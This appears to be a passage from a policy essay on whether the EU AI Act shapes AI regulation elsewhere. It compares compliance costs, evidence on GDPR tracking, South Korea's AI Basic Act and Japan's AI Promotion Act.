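Christoph argued in April 2026, in an article that Schwab and colleagues summarise, that the AI Act would spread less than the GDPR. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data, and afterwards they had no economic reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. AI providers, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the risk assessments and disclosures, giving European customers the full set of documents and other customers the minimum. Keeping two tiers costs little because the main expense is building the model, which the provider has already paid for.

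Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how the market is structured. A social network is hard to divide by country because its value lies in connecting everyone. AI applications are more like plug-ins. Customers can switch to another model, and software developers or carmakers adapt the applications to particular uses. Crum concludes that providers can easily vary them by market, "certainly" where the AI is built into a car or a medical device.

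Engler predicted the opposite for the same products. Each seems right about a different cost. A manufacturer can build one scanner and load different software in different countries, so production doesn't require a single version. But if the European rules change how the software reads a scan, the manufacturer must test and maintain two programs, and possibly get both approved. Crum's claim is most convincing where a company can meet the duty with documents.

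The earlier example of a firm choosing between one version and two has a different result under these conditions. In that example, a second version of a device cost 150,000 euros a year. Suppose the firm sells recruitment software instead, and a separate version for its home market costs only 5,000 euros a year, which covers a second set of documents and a setting that depends on the customer's country. Some European duties, such as human review, still cost 5 euros for each licence sold, while others, such as keeping logs, cost 10 cents.

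| Home sales a year | Extending a €5 duty to home customers | Extending a €0.10 duty to home customers | Keeping a second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | €2,500 | €50 | €5,000 |
| 20,000 | €100,000 | €2,000 | €5,000 |
| 200,000 | €1,000,000 | €20,000 | €5,000 |

In the device example, the firm with 20,000 home sales sold its strict version at home and had good reason to ask for a matching law. In the software example, it saves 95,000 euros a year by leaving human review out of the home version. A matching law would end that saving, so the firm would probably oppose it unless it could raise its prices. Only firms with fewer than 1,000 home sales would still extend the 5-euro duty voluntarily, compared with a limit of 30,000 in the device example.

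The firm would still extend logging to its home customers, because 2,000 euros is less than 5,000. Neither the firm nor its government has to apply the whole Act at home. Exporters like this one might support a home law that copied only the cheap duties. Such a law would look European but require much less of companies.

Even if companies did apply the Act worldwide, it might not protect people's fundamental rights well. Crum reports an objection by Almada and Radu (2024), who argue that the Act tries to protect these rights with a template made for product safety, which is much too limited for the purpose.

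### When the rule changes the model

Christoph made an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models. Reducing their risks may eventually require changing the model itself, and the EU could then influence practice elsewhere if it specified its requirements early enough. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda had argued in October 2025 that this was already happening. She argued that all the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that customising models for each market would cost so much that the code becomes the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it.

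The code is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they meet the Act's duties. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must assess a model's systemic risks and, if these are unacceptable, reduce them before going ahead. One way to do so is to filter the training data. A developer that has removed material on biological weapons from that data would have to train the model further, or train another one, to offer that knowledge to customers in Brazil.

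Other safety measures are easier to vary by country. A filter that blocks dangerous requests runs alongside the model, so a developer could in principle set it differently for each country. Iradukunda's argument therefore holds best for choices that developers make during training. Some of those choices also predate the code. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with those that leading companies had already adopted voluntarily. The EU can't be credited with measures that a company was already taking worldwide.

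The clearest case of a company changing its product worldwide because of the Act comes from the transparency rules, which now require providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. Plain text is difficult to mark because it has nowhere to hide a label. The more advanced methods slightly alter the model's choice of words to create a pattern that a detector can find. Anthropic adopted such a method for Claude in every country. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the British law firm, reports that Anthropic explicitly linked the decision to the Act.

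Slaughter and May suspect that the worldwide rollout may have had more to do with computing power, because running different models for different regions takes a great deal of it. That explanation supports the theory, because a European rule would have given Anthropic a reason to mark text, and the computing power needed to run a second version would have given it a reason to do so everywhere. Some users objected that the mark could affect the output, so other developers may hesitate to do the same.

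If an exporter in a middle power such as Korea builds its product on a model that already marks its text, it doesn't need to design its own mark, and it sells the marked product both at home and in Europe. A local rival that uses the same model also gets the mark, so a home law on marking text would cost neither firm much and would give the exporter no advantage. Exporters might not object to such a law, but they would have little reason to spend money lobbying for it.

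### What AI developers have done so far

Most leading developers have signed the code of practice. By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and two developers from outside the United States and China, Mistral and Cohere. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a leading provider that declined objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act requires.

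A signature is weak evidence of what a company does outside Europe. Slaughter and May describe providers signing because of pressure from the European authorities and because competitors have signed, without a clear idea of how much legal protection they will get. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, describes a developer's compliance team deciding whether to write its safety report for Europe alone or in a form that regulators elsewhere could also accept. He warned in a later article that companies left without guidance build temporary systems for each jurisdiction, which become expensive to unify. The longer the EU takes to finish its guidance, the more permanent the split between companies' practices in Europe and elsewhere could become.

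Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Apple held back new AI features from iPhones in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, and Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models there because the rules were unpredictable. The AI Act was not the deciding factor in either case, but both companies evidently found it practical to treat Europe separately. Slaughter and May expect the AI Act to cause similar delays, partly because companies would have to make some of the changes in the model itself. The cost of a second version can therefore lead a developer either to offer the European version everywhere or to delay its release in Europe.

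Language-model providers' privacy policies contain signs of both a single worldwide approach and separate regional ones. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 policy versions and 115 supporting documents from 11 providers in five countries, including Mistral, Cohere and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, and providers' disclosures differ between regions. But some providers have replaced references to particular laws with broader phrases, which would suit a single text for many countries. Providers often revised their policies when they launched products, and regulatory pressure tended to affect them more slowly.

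These are changes in what companies write, and their handling of data may be more or less uniform than their documents suggest. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, similarly argues that the test for the AI Act is whether people can challenge harmful outcomes, rather than whether companies mention the Act in their policies.

### What websites do with European privacy law

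The GDPR offers a better test of what companies do, because it has applied long enough to show which practices they settled on. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), Yu, Yin and Zimmeck loaded the same 525 popular websites from servers in ten countries in January 2025 and recorded the connections to companies that track users for advertising, analytics or social media. Their program never clicked on a cookie banner. Under EU law that counts as refusing consent, so a site that obeys the law should track European visitors less.

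On the same 420 websites, all of which loaded in every country, visitors from Germany and Spain encountered an average of 4.8 tracker connections per site, compared with 9.7 for visitors from the other eight countries. The average for California was 11.7.

Cookie banners have spread further outside Europe than protection from tracking has. Of the 420 sites, 119 showed a banner in all ten countries, which Yu and colleagues call a moderate Brussels effect. Another 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain, and 97 showed none anywhere. They describe EU law as mainly a "Brussels shield", which protects people in Europe but does little for anyone else. Even a banner that appears everywhere can limit tracking more in some countries than in others. On a sample of 36 sites, visitors who ignored the banner instead of accepting it met 48.5 percent fewer trackers in Germany, but only 21.1 percent fewer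 in the United States.

Websites can also easily separate European visitors from everyone else, because they can buy a location service instead of building one. Nearly a quarter of the page loads contacted the one run by OneTrust, a company that sells consent banners.

The study can't prove that the law caused the difference. It counts connections rather than the data companies keep, and a server in Berlin is only a rough substitute for a German user. Still, it is hard to think of another reason why the same site would contact half as many trackers when visited from Europe.

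This conflicts with part of Christoph's argument. He treated the GDPR as the law companies couldn't split by region, but on the web they did. His account may still be right about data storage, which is harder to rearrange for each visitor. His prediction that companies will split the AI Act also becomes more plausible if they split even the EU's most influential digital law where doing so was easy. Tracking is an extreme case, though, because each tracker a site removes may reduce its advertising income. Most AI duties don't reduce income this way, and companies may be more willing to apply them outside Europe.

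### Exporters in Asia

Most of this evidence concerns American companies, and exporters in middle powers may behave differently. They are usually smaller, so maintaining a second version of a product is harder for them, but they may also sell so little in Europe that leaving the market is cheaper than complying.

The EU AI Act's reach makes leaving the EU market more attractive. Slaughter and May give the example of content generated in India that a user shares on social media in the EU, which could bring the original provider under the Act. The European Commission's guidelines say that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough by itself, but they don't make clear what a provider must do to rely on that. Some non-EU providers must also appoint a representative in the EU, who has legal duties of their own. Slaughter and May expect providers to respond with strict terms of use and,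 where possible, technical barriers that keep their output out of Europe. A small exporter that did this would have no EU-compliant version of its product to offer at home.

Crum, like the Korean executive whom 이 and 남 interviewed, thinks regulation may benefit companies by helping customers trust their products. Slaughter and May's clients seem less sure. Many companies doubt that a law calling their product "high-risk" will help them sell it, particularly if they have already spent heavily on making it safe. An exporter that shares this doubt has a reason to oppose a domestic law that copies the European label, even if the exporter could easily meet the requirements.

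A European-style law may do little to change what firms do in the country that adopts it. South Korea, for example, requires opt-in consent for tracking, as the EU does, and the European Commission has found its data protection adequate. Yu and colleagues also examined 525 of the most popular sites with Korean addresses. About 76 percent connected to at least one tracker, but only 1.8 percent showed a cookie banner, the lowest share of the ten countries. Yu and colleagues suggest that many sites don't comply with the law. On average, the Korean sites contacted about as few trackers as Spanish sites did, so users were not necessarily worse off.

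Exporters could instead show good practice through ISO/IEC 42001, the voluntary management standard for AI. Infosys, which sells IT services from India to clients around the world, says it was one of the first companies in its industry to be certified. Such a management system usually covers how a company works rather than a single market, so it favours using one approach everywhere. Certification is also a fairly cheap way to reassure European customers.

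But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't replace compliance with the AI Act, because it is not one of the EU's harmonised standards. Like ISO 14001, it may satisfy foreign buyers without any change in the exporter's home law. The number of certified firms would therefore be weak evidence of whether exporters want their governments to copy the EU's rules.

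## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is a good place to look for exporters who have pushed for a strict AI law at home. Its economy depends on exports of cars, chips and electronics, it has already changed its data protection law to suit the EU, and its AI law binds companies across the whole economy. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

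### What the law requires

The duties fall on "AI business operators", a term that covers companies that develop AI or build products or services on someone else's AI. The most demanding duties concern high-impact AI, the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk systems. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists ten high-impact areas: energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions about individuals such as hiring and lending, transport, decisions by public bodies, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add others by decree.

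이 (2026), a lawyer at Hwawoo, explains in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* that whether a system used in one of these areas is high-impact also depends on a second step in the ministry's guidelines. This step weighs how serious, frequent and widespread the harm could be, and how far a person really makes the decision. A program that corrects spelling in CVs only helps the recruiter, while one that ranks applicants in effect decides who fails, even if a manager approves every ranking without reading it.

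Companies apply this test themselves before launch, and may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, to confirm the result. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, an operator of a high-impact system must carry out a risk management plan, be able to explain the main criteria behind the system's results, protect users, provide for human oversight and keep records documenting these measures. Operators need only "endeavor" to assess the effect on fundamental rights, but public bodies must favour assessed products when they buy high-impact AI.

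Transparency duties apply more widely. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI, and must label what generative AI produces. Sounds, images and video that people could mistake for real need a clear notice. Other content may carry an invisible label in its metadata, as Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports.

The law adds safety duties for the largest models. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the International Trade Administration's guide for American exporters, lists the criteria as more than 10^26 operations of training compute, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling incidents and report the results to the ministry. According to the estimates Schwab and colleagues used,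 no company based in Korea had reached 10^26 operations by the end of July 2026, so these duties probably bind only foreign developers for now.

Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they meet any of three conditions: total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year, AI-service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million daily users in Korea. The Asia Business Daily reported in *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* that the requirement applies to both companies.

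The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can fine a company directly for failing to tell users in advance about AI or for failing to appoint a representative. For other breaches, according to the legal guide Chambers, it can fine only a company that has ignored a corrective order. The duties already apply, but for at least the first year the ministry is generally neither investigating nor fining companies, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that official documents promised an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

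### What Korea took from the EU AI Act and what it left out

| Subject | EU AI Act | Korean AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine | None |
| Sensitive uses | High-risk: listed uses, and safety components of certain products | High-impact: ten areas, if the effect on people is significant |
| Duties on those systems | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, security | Risk management, explanation, user protection, human oversight, documentation |
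| Check before sale | Conformity assessment by the maker or an outside body | The operator's own review of whether the system is high-impact |
| General-purpose models | Duties on every provider, heavier ones presumed above 10^25 operations | Safety duties only above 10^26 operations, with further criteria |
| Foreign companies | Covered if they sell in the EU or someone uses their output there | Covered if their conduct affects the Korean market or Korean users |
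| Highest fine | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover | 30 million won |

Korea's Act follows the structure of the EU's AI Act. Both laws identify sensitive uses of AI and attach similar duties to them, set transparency rules for generative AI, and apply to companies abroad. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, says Korea borrowed the EU's language on risk and transparency but not its inspections before launch.

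The Korean statute requires an operator of a high-impact system to review the system itself and keep the documents. The reporting duty applies to the largest models. Some accounts make the law sound stricter than it is. CEPA says that developers of high-impact systems file a risk review with the ministry. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Balancing Risk and Innovation*, from the American technology industry, says they must submit risk assessments to the authorities before deployment.

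Because of these differences, complying with the Act would only partly prepare Korean exporters for the EU's rules. A Korean maker of diagnostic software could reuse some of its risk plans and records in Europe, but it would still have to pass a conformity assessment there. Carmakers would benefit even less. Korea put transport on its high-impact list, whereas the EU will regulate AI in cars mainly through vehicle approval, so a Korean carmaker would have to meet the European requirements separately. A Korean developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to be in Europe's top tier but would fall below the Korean threshold.

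That threshold matches California's, not the EU's. *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, by Haggard and McKinney (2026), also notes that the Korean decrees match California's rules on some important points. Canada may have influenced the Act too. An article from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, finds that the Act's provisions resemble Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as well as the EU's, including in how they define high-impact AI.

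### How nineteen bills became one law

Korean legislators introduced their first comprehensive AI bill in 2021, the year the European Commission published its own proposal, but the Korean bill didn't pass. A bill on AI liability followed in February 2023. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea* (2023), its stated reasons were that the EU, the United States and China were competing to invest in AI and build legal foundations for it to keep their economies competitive. The sponsors presented the EU mainly as a rival to keep up with, rather than as a market whose rules Korean firms had to meet.

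The National Assembly elected in April 2024 started over on AI legislation. That November, a subcommittee reviewed the pending bills together and merged them into one text. *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, counts nineteen bills: five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from members of both. With so many sponsors, it would have been hard for any one industry to write the law.

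The Assembly passed the merged bill on 26 December 2024, the same month that President Yoon declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him. In *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, the law professor Kyoungjin Choi stresses that both sides overwhelmingly supported the bill. In a statement on the day the bill passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) presented the Act as a way to set up national AI bodies, support research, training data and data centres, and build trust in high-impact and generative AI.

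The ministry then had to write the Enforcement Decree, which contains the details. It missed its target of June 2025, released a draft in September and opened a formal comment period in November (Lee, 2026, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*).

In April 2025 the minister reaffirmed the government's policy of minimum regulation (International Trade Administration, 2025). His successor, Bae Kyunghoon, said the Act's enforcement decree would help Korea "become a global leader in AI" (The Asia Business Daily, *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*).

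Members of the Democratic Party proposed in April 2025 to delay parts of the Act, and Lee mentions a proposal to postpone it until January 2029. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* in December 2025 that the ministry had refused to suspend the duties and promised flexible enforcement instead.

### Who asked for what

No exporter appears to have asked for the Act in order to sell in Europe. The closest example is the AI executive 이 and 남 interviewed, who hoped for a gain in trust. But he was talking about the European law, in August 2026, more than a year and a half after the Act passed. He asked the Korean government to support a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can develop and test AI systems.

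Naver and Kakao, the largest Korean internet companies, earn most of their revenue at home. By the cost argument, they have little reason to want a strict home law, because it would raise the cost of most of what they sell. Carmakers and electronics companies are more likely to want one, but 박 (2026) reports in *사내용 AI까지 규제?* that their main business federation, the Federation of Korean Industries, asked for relief in October 2026. The federation, whose members include the country's biggest exporters, proposed nineteen changes to the Act. The federation objected in particular that AI used only inside a company is subject to the same rules as AI for customers.

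Smaller firms mainly wanted more time. In a December 2025 Startup Alliance survey cited by Lee, 98 percent of 101 AI start-ups didn't feel ready to comply. Firms that found the Korean duties difficult were presumably not already meeting stricter European ones, so they couldn't have gained from imposing compliance costs on others.

Foreign companies didn't behave as investing up predicts either. The CCIA, an American technology industry association, asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers from those of deployers and to narrow the definition of a user (CCIA 2025). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, later praised Korea for spending the first year on guidance instead of punishment. According to 심 (2026), AWS also warned that differing national rules discourage investment in AI, and favoured rules based on international standards. Big suppliers may well want uniform rules, but not necessarily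 strict ones.

Civil society groups wanted stronger protection. APC and Jinbonet (2025), two digital rights organisations, describe public bodies and companies adopting AI that can be unstable, opaque and biased, or that is used for surveillance. Lee adds that Korea's human rights commission expected the decree's vagueness to create loopholes. She cites the chatbot Grok, which turned ordinary photographs into sexual images in January 2026. The Act would have required a label on such images but wouldn't have protected the people in them, although a separate Korean law punishes making sexual deepfakes for distribution.

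### The first ten months

When the Act took effect, the ministry issued five sets of guidelines, on transparency, safety, identifying high-impact AI, operators' duties and impact assessment. It also opened a help desk, which had received 461 online queries by late September, 212 of them about transparency and 117 about the high-impact test (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Companies complained that an invisible label helps them little, because they must also tell users about the AI at least once in text or speech. They also found "significant impact", the key phrase in the high-impact test, too vague.

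The law's scope is unsettled for in-house AI, which the Federation of Korean Industries complained about. 이 (2026), another Hwawoo lawyer, writes in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that a company doesn't become an operator just because its staff summarise documents with AI. Other lawyers worry that the law covers too little. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 김 (2026) reports the lawyer Kang Ji-won's example of a bank that screens loan applicants with its own AI. The bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and therefore owes applicants no notice. The EU AI Act leaves less room for this argument because it also covers companies that use a system in their own work.

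The first substantial amendments added support for industry. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when buying goods and services. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains that the industry's own association confirms which products qualify. The amendments also allow subsidies for people who have difficulty using AI, let ministries draw on a state venture fund for AI start-ups, and set rules for new research institutes.

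안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, some to tighten it and others to loosen it. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security, and another would classify AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact. A third would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from labelling. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports that the national AI strategy committee decided in November to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones.

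The Act has almost no enforcement record because investigations and fines are largely on hold during a grace period due to end in January 2027. In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for an extension, arguing that fines would cause confusion while the detailed criteria remain unsettled (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”*). The ministry aims to publish revised guidelines on high-impact AI in January, and by the middle of the year at the latest (서울신문, 2026, *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”*). If fines start on schedule, companies could face them before they have the new guidelines.

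The EU began enforcing its transparency and general-purpose model rules in August 2026, with little effect on the Korean debate. Choi told 이 and 남 that Korean companies had long been thinking about these issues, so he expected no major immediate impact. He thought the Korean government might consult the EU's detailed criteria when it amends its own rules on deepfakes and high-impact AI.

### Trading up, imitation or industrial policy

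Korea has some of the features that trading up predicts. It passed a binding law with penalties nearly five months after the EU AI Act entered into force, and it had already tightened its data protection law during talks with Brussels. Haggard and McKinney, who advise on AI diplomacy, argue that safety proposals succeed in Seoul when advocates present them as a way to make Korean AI exportable and trusted. But this is advice on persuading officials, not evidence that exporters lobbied for the law, and the known requests from business suggest the opposite.

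The law's contents also don't fit trading up well. An exporter that already complied with European rules would want its local rivals to face the same costs, but the Korean fine is too small to ensure this. In the earlier software example, a firm with 20,000 home customers saved 95,000 euros a year by leaving out human review. A rival that did the same in Korea and ignored a corrective order would risk a fine of less than a fifth of that saving, though the ministry could also order it to stop. The Act also has no test procedure that would help a product enter the European market. Article 22, on overseas expansion, offers exporters government support.

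Imitation explains the content of the duties better than market access does. Korea seems to have drawn on several foreign texts, including a Canadian bill that had not become law and so gave exporters no reason to want Korea to match it. Korea also adopted duties on frontier models of a kind no Korean company had yet trained. A country might copy such duties even if no exporter needed them. However, similar wording doesn't prove copying, and Korean legislators changed or dropped much of what they could have taken from the EU.

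The evidence that the Act is industrial policy comes mostly from the rest of the statute. Of the 46 articles listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), 17 are in the chapter on developing the technology and the industry. Only six, Articles 31 to 36, set out companies' duties, and one of those is the voluntary impact assessment. Lee reports that legislators describe 80 to 90 percent of the Act as promotion, and this count roughly supports them. The government's AI plan, the 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), lists regulatory reform among the means of making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. 양's *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), written for a state research institute, similarly describes the Act as a mixture of the European and American approaches that leans towards industry.

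Korean scandals probably account for some of the Act's binding duties. Industrial policy doesn't explain these duties, since a government can fund data centres without them. In 2021 a company withdrew its chatbot Iruda within two weeks of launch because of its abusive language, and in 2024 Telegram users made sexual deepfakes, mostly of underage girls. These cases gave legislators a reason to regulate that was unrelated to trade, and they fit the labelling rules particularly well.

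Industrial policy therefore seems to best explain the Act as a whole, while imitation and domestic concerns seem to explain most of its duties. Market access may have made a European-looking law more attractive, but it is the least supported explanation. The low fines and grace period also fit regulatory chill, though the ministry kept the duties when companies asked it to suspend them. The case for trading up will be stronger if the revised high-impact guidelines adopt the EU's definitions and exporters support the change.

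## Japan, Taiwan and Singapore

South Korea's AI law imposes duties on companies, though the fines are low. Japan, Taiwan and Singapore also depend on foreign customers but impose almost no such duties. Singapore has no general AI law even though its exports are worth more than its annual output, so dependence on exports is not enough on its own to push a government towards strict AI law.

What these countries export is part of the explanation. Taiwan's biggest exports are chips and servers, which the EU AI Act doesn't regulate as AI systems, and Japan's cars are mostly regulated under vehicle approval rules instead. Products the Act covers directly, such as medical devices, make up a smaller share of exports.

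### What Japan's law obliges companies to do

Japan's parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on 4 June and the rest, according to the OECD, on 1 September. The Act mainly places duties on the government, which must support research, share computing facilities and data, train specialists and adopt a national AI plan. A new headquarters drafts the plan. The prime minister chairs it, and every cabinet minister is a member.

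Article 7 of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025) covers companies that develop, sell or use AI. The Act's clearest provision for businesses encourages them to use more AI. In the official translation, they are "to endeavor" to use it to become more efficient and create new industries. They also "must cooperate" with government measures, but the Act doesn't define cooperation or set a penalty for refusing it.

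Two other articles let the government influence companies. Article 13 requires it to write guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 requires it to study cases where AI has harmed people's rights, then give guidance and advice or take "other necessary measures". Officials could investigate a harmful chatbot and advise its developer to change it, but they couldn't fine the developer under this Act. Older laws on fraud, defamation, privacy and product safety still apply. The Act doesn't mention foreign companies, but according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, discussions in the Diet clarified that it should apply to them too.

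Japan's government adopted its main guideline under the Act on 19 December 2025 and its first national plan four days later. In the plan, the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), the Cabinet Office promised to roughly double the staff of the country's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates advanced models. The institute can test a model but has no power of its own to make a developer change it. This is common among middle powers. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample the power to act on their findings.

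### Whether companies comply without being forced

Japanese ministries often steer companies through advice instead of punishment, a tradition that the International Bar Association's *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI* calls "regulation by guidance". Haggard and McKinney similarly expect the detail of Japan's AI policy to come from ministry guidance. In its interim report of February 2025, the expert panel behind the Act (the AI Strategic Council and its study group) argued that merely stating companies' responsibilities in a statute could have some disciplining effect on both Japanese and foreign businesses, even without penalties.

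The panel thought Japanese companies' respect for the law made guidance effective, but it also saw this respect as a reason to avoid stricter rules. It warned that if the government introduced binding rules, companies might become so anxious to comply that they would hesitate to develop new services.

According to the panel's summary of public comments, JEITA, the electronics industry's association, disputed the premise. It pointed out that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, so policy shouldn't rest on how Japanese firms behave, and added that many foreign companies have higher ethical standards than Japanese ones. The panel's report reproduces a 2023 survey by the consultancy PwC, in which fewer Japanese than American companies were taking steps to govern AI risks. The survey predates the government's current guidelines for business, so it isn't evidence that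 those guidelines have failed, but it gives little support to the idea that Japanese firms will govern AI risks with only light prompting from the government.

Government purchasing can put more pressure on companies than advice does. In the first plan, the government promised to lead in buying AI appropriately, and so help make the AI used across Japan reliable and transparent. A company that ignored the guidelines could lose a contract, though it wouldn't be fined. As an indication of scale, the Cabinet Office reports in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) that 180,000 government employees already have access to the state's own AI service.

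This pressure works only on firms that sell to the state or hope to. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026) complained in June that public tenders require excessive specifications and a track record, which makes it hard for start-ups and good domestic software firms to take part. A start-up that can't win public contracts loses nothing by ignoring the conditions attached to them.

### What Japan's government and industry wanted

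The government's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* gives two reasons for a new law: Japan was lagging in the development and use of AI, and many citizens were worried about AI. In a survey included in an earlier draft of the panel's report, the AI Strategic Council's *Interim Report* (2024), only 13 percent of Japanese respondents thought they could use AI safely under existing rules, and 77 percent thought AI needed regulation.

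According to CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Japan was ambitious about regulating AI in the first half of 2024, but the panel had become much more cautious by February 2025. It recommended relying on existing laws first and adding binding rules only where voluntary efforts weren't enough.

When the panel asked for comments on its draft, individuals sent 4,217 and companies and other organisations sent 340. Many individuals wanted a law with penalties, compulsory disclosure of training data and protection against deepfakes. Some said that Japan should learn from the EU. The government replied mainly that existing criminal law covers misuse of AI, and it added to the report some points for future guidelines.

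The companies and associations mostly asked for clear definitions, modest reporting duties and consistency with other countries' rules:

- JEITA wanted certification to follow international standards as closely as possible and not a scheme unique to Japan. It also wanted Japan to take account of the EU AI Act when defining developers, providers and users.
- Salesforce warned that rules peculiar to Japan could raise compliance costs for Japanese firms trying to sell abroad.
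- Microsoft praised Japan's voluntary guidelines and made a similar point about foreign markets.
- The Japan Association of New Economy opposed penalties because they might discourage research. It also wanted credit scoring, a high-risk use in Europe, left out of any new law because Japanese lending law already covers it.
- SoftBank wanted the same rules for domestic and foreign companies. It feared that some foreign firms would weigh the risk of a penalty against the profit and gain an advantage over Japanese developers.

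Trading up predicts that exporters that already meet European rules will want the same rules imposed on local firms that don't. SoftBank's request comes closest to this, because the company wanted rules that would restrain its competitors, but those competitors were foreign developers selling in Japan. JEITA, whose members include large exporters, wanted Japanese evidence to count abroad rather than a copy of the EU's law at home. Its request would help exporters without changing what anyone must do in Japan.

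The panel's fear of discouraging companies resembles regulatory chill, though it worried less about foreign investors leaving than about Japanese firms holding back.

### The Hiroshima Process as an alternative to copying the EU

Japan has put more effort into international rules than into domestic ones. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced principles for everyone involved with AI and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems. The trade publication PPC Land lists eleven areas of action in the code, including risk management, transparency and methods for showing where content came from.

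The G7 later added a reporting framework. Companies answer questions about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers without certifying that they are true. Customers, campaigners and competitors can use the reports to compare companies, and one report can serve readers in many countries. By March 2026, 25 companies had published reports. The Friends Group of governments that support the process had grown from 49 countries and regions to 66 in under two years.

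This approach aims for interoperability, meaning that countries' rules may differ as long as companies can satisfy them with largely the same work. The panel justified it on commercial grounds, arguing that if Japan's norms fit with international ones, Japanese firms can enter foreign markets smoothly and people in Japan can use AI services from around the world. Japan doesn't have to adopt the EU's duties for this to work, but other governments have to accept the common code as useful evidence.

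It is uncertain whether the EU will accept the Hiroshima Process code of conduct. A speaker at a University of Tokyo (2025) event said that the EU had been active in G7 talks on the process, but questioned how well it would fit with the AI Act. The code also concerns advanced models, so it would do little for a Japanese company selling diagnostic software in Germany. That company must still complete the EU's conformity assessment, whatever its model supplier has reported to the OECD.

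The process may be more useful in markets that have no detailed AI law. The first and second plans both promise to help Japan's AI industry expand abroad, particularly in the "Global South", meaning mostly poorer countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Ministers from Japan and Southeast Asia agreed in January 2025 to cooperate on AI policy, partly to make the Hiroshima code work alongside the region's own voluntary guide, according to panel minutes published by Japan's Cabinet Office. If many of Japan's future AI customers are in markets without detailed AI laws, a strict European-style law would bring little extra access.

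Japan's approach may also be easier for such governments to copy. In Transformer's *Japan's unusual approach to AI policy*, the legal scholar Kyoko Yoshinaga recommends soft law as a starting point for countries that lack the capacity to enforce comprehensive rules. The University of Tokyo speaker recalled that officials from the Middle East nodded strongly when he told them he thought the EU Act contained many excessive elements.

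The Japanese government is working directly on the technical rules its exporters face abroad. The second plan calls for Japan to lead the writing of international standards for autonomous driving. That could help carmakers more than adopting rules that match the AI Act would.

### Taiwan's law leaves the duties for later

Taiwan's AI Basic Act is closer to instructions for the government than rules for companies. The cabinet sent its draft to the legislature in August 2025, and legislators passed the Act that December. It took effect in January 2026, not January 2025 as PPC Land reports.

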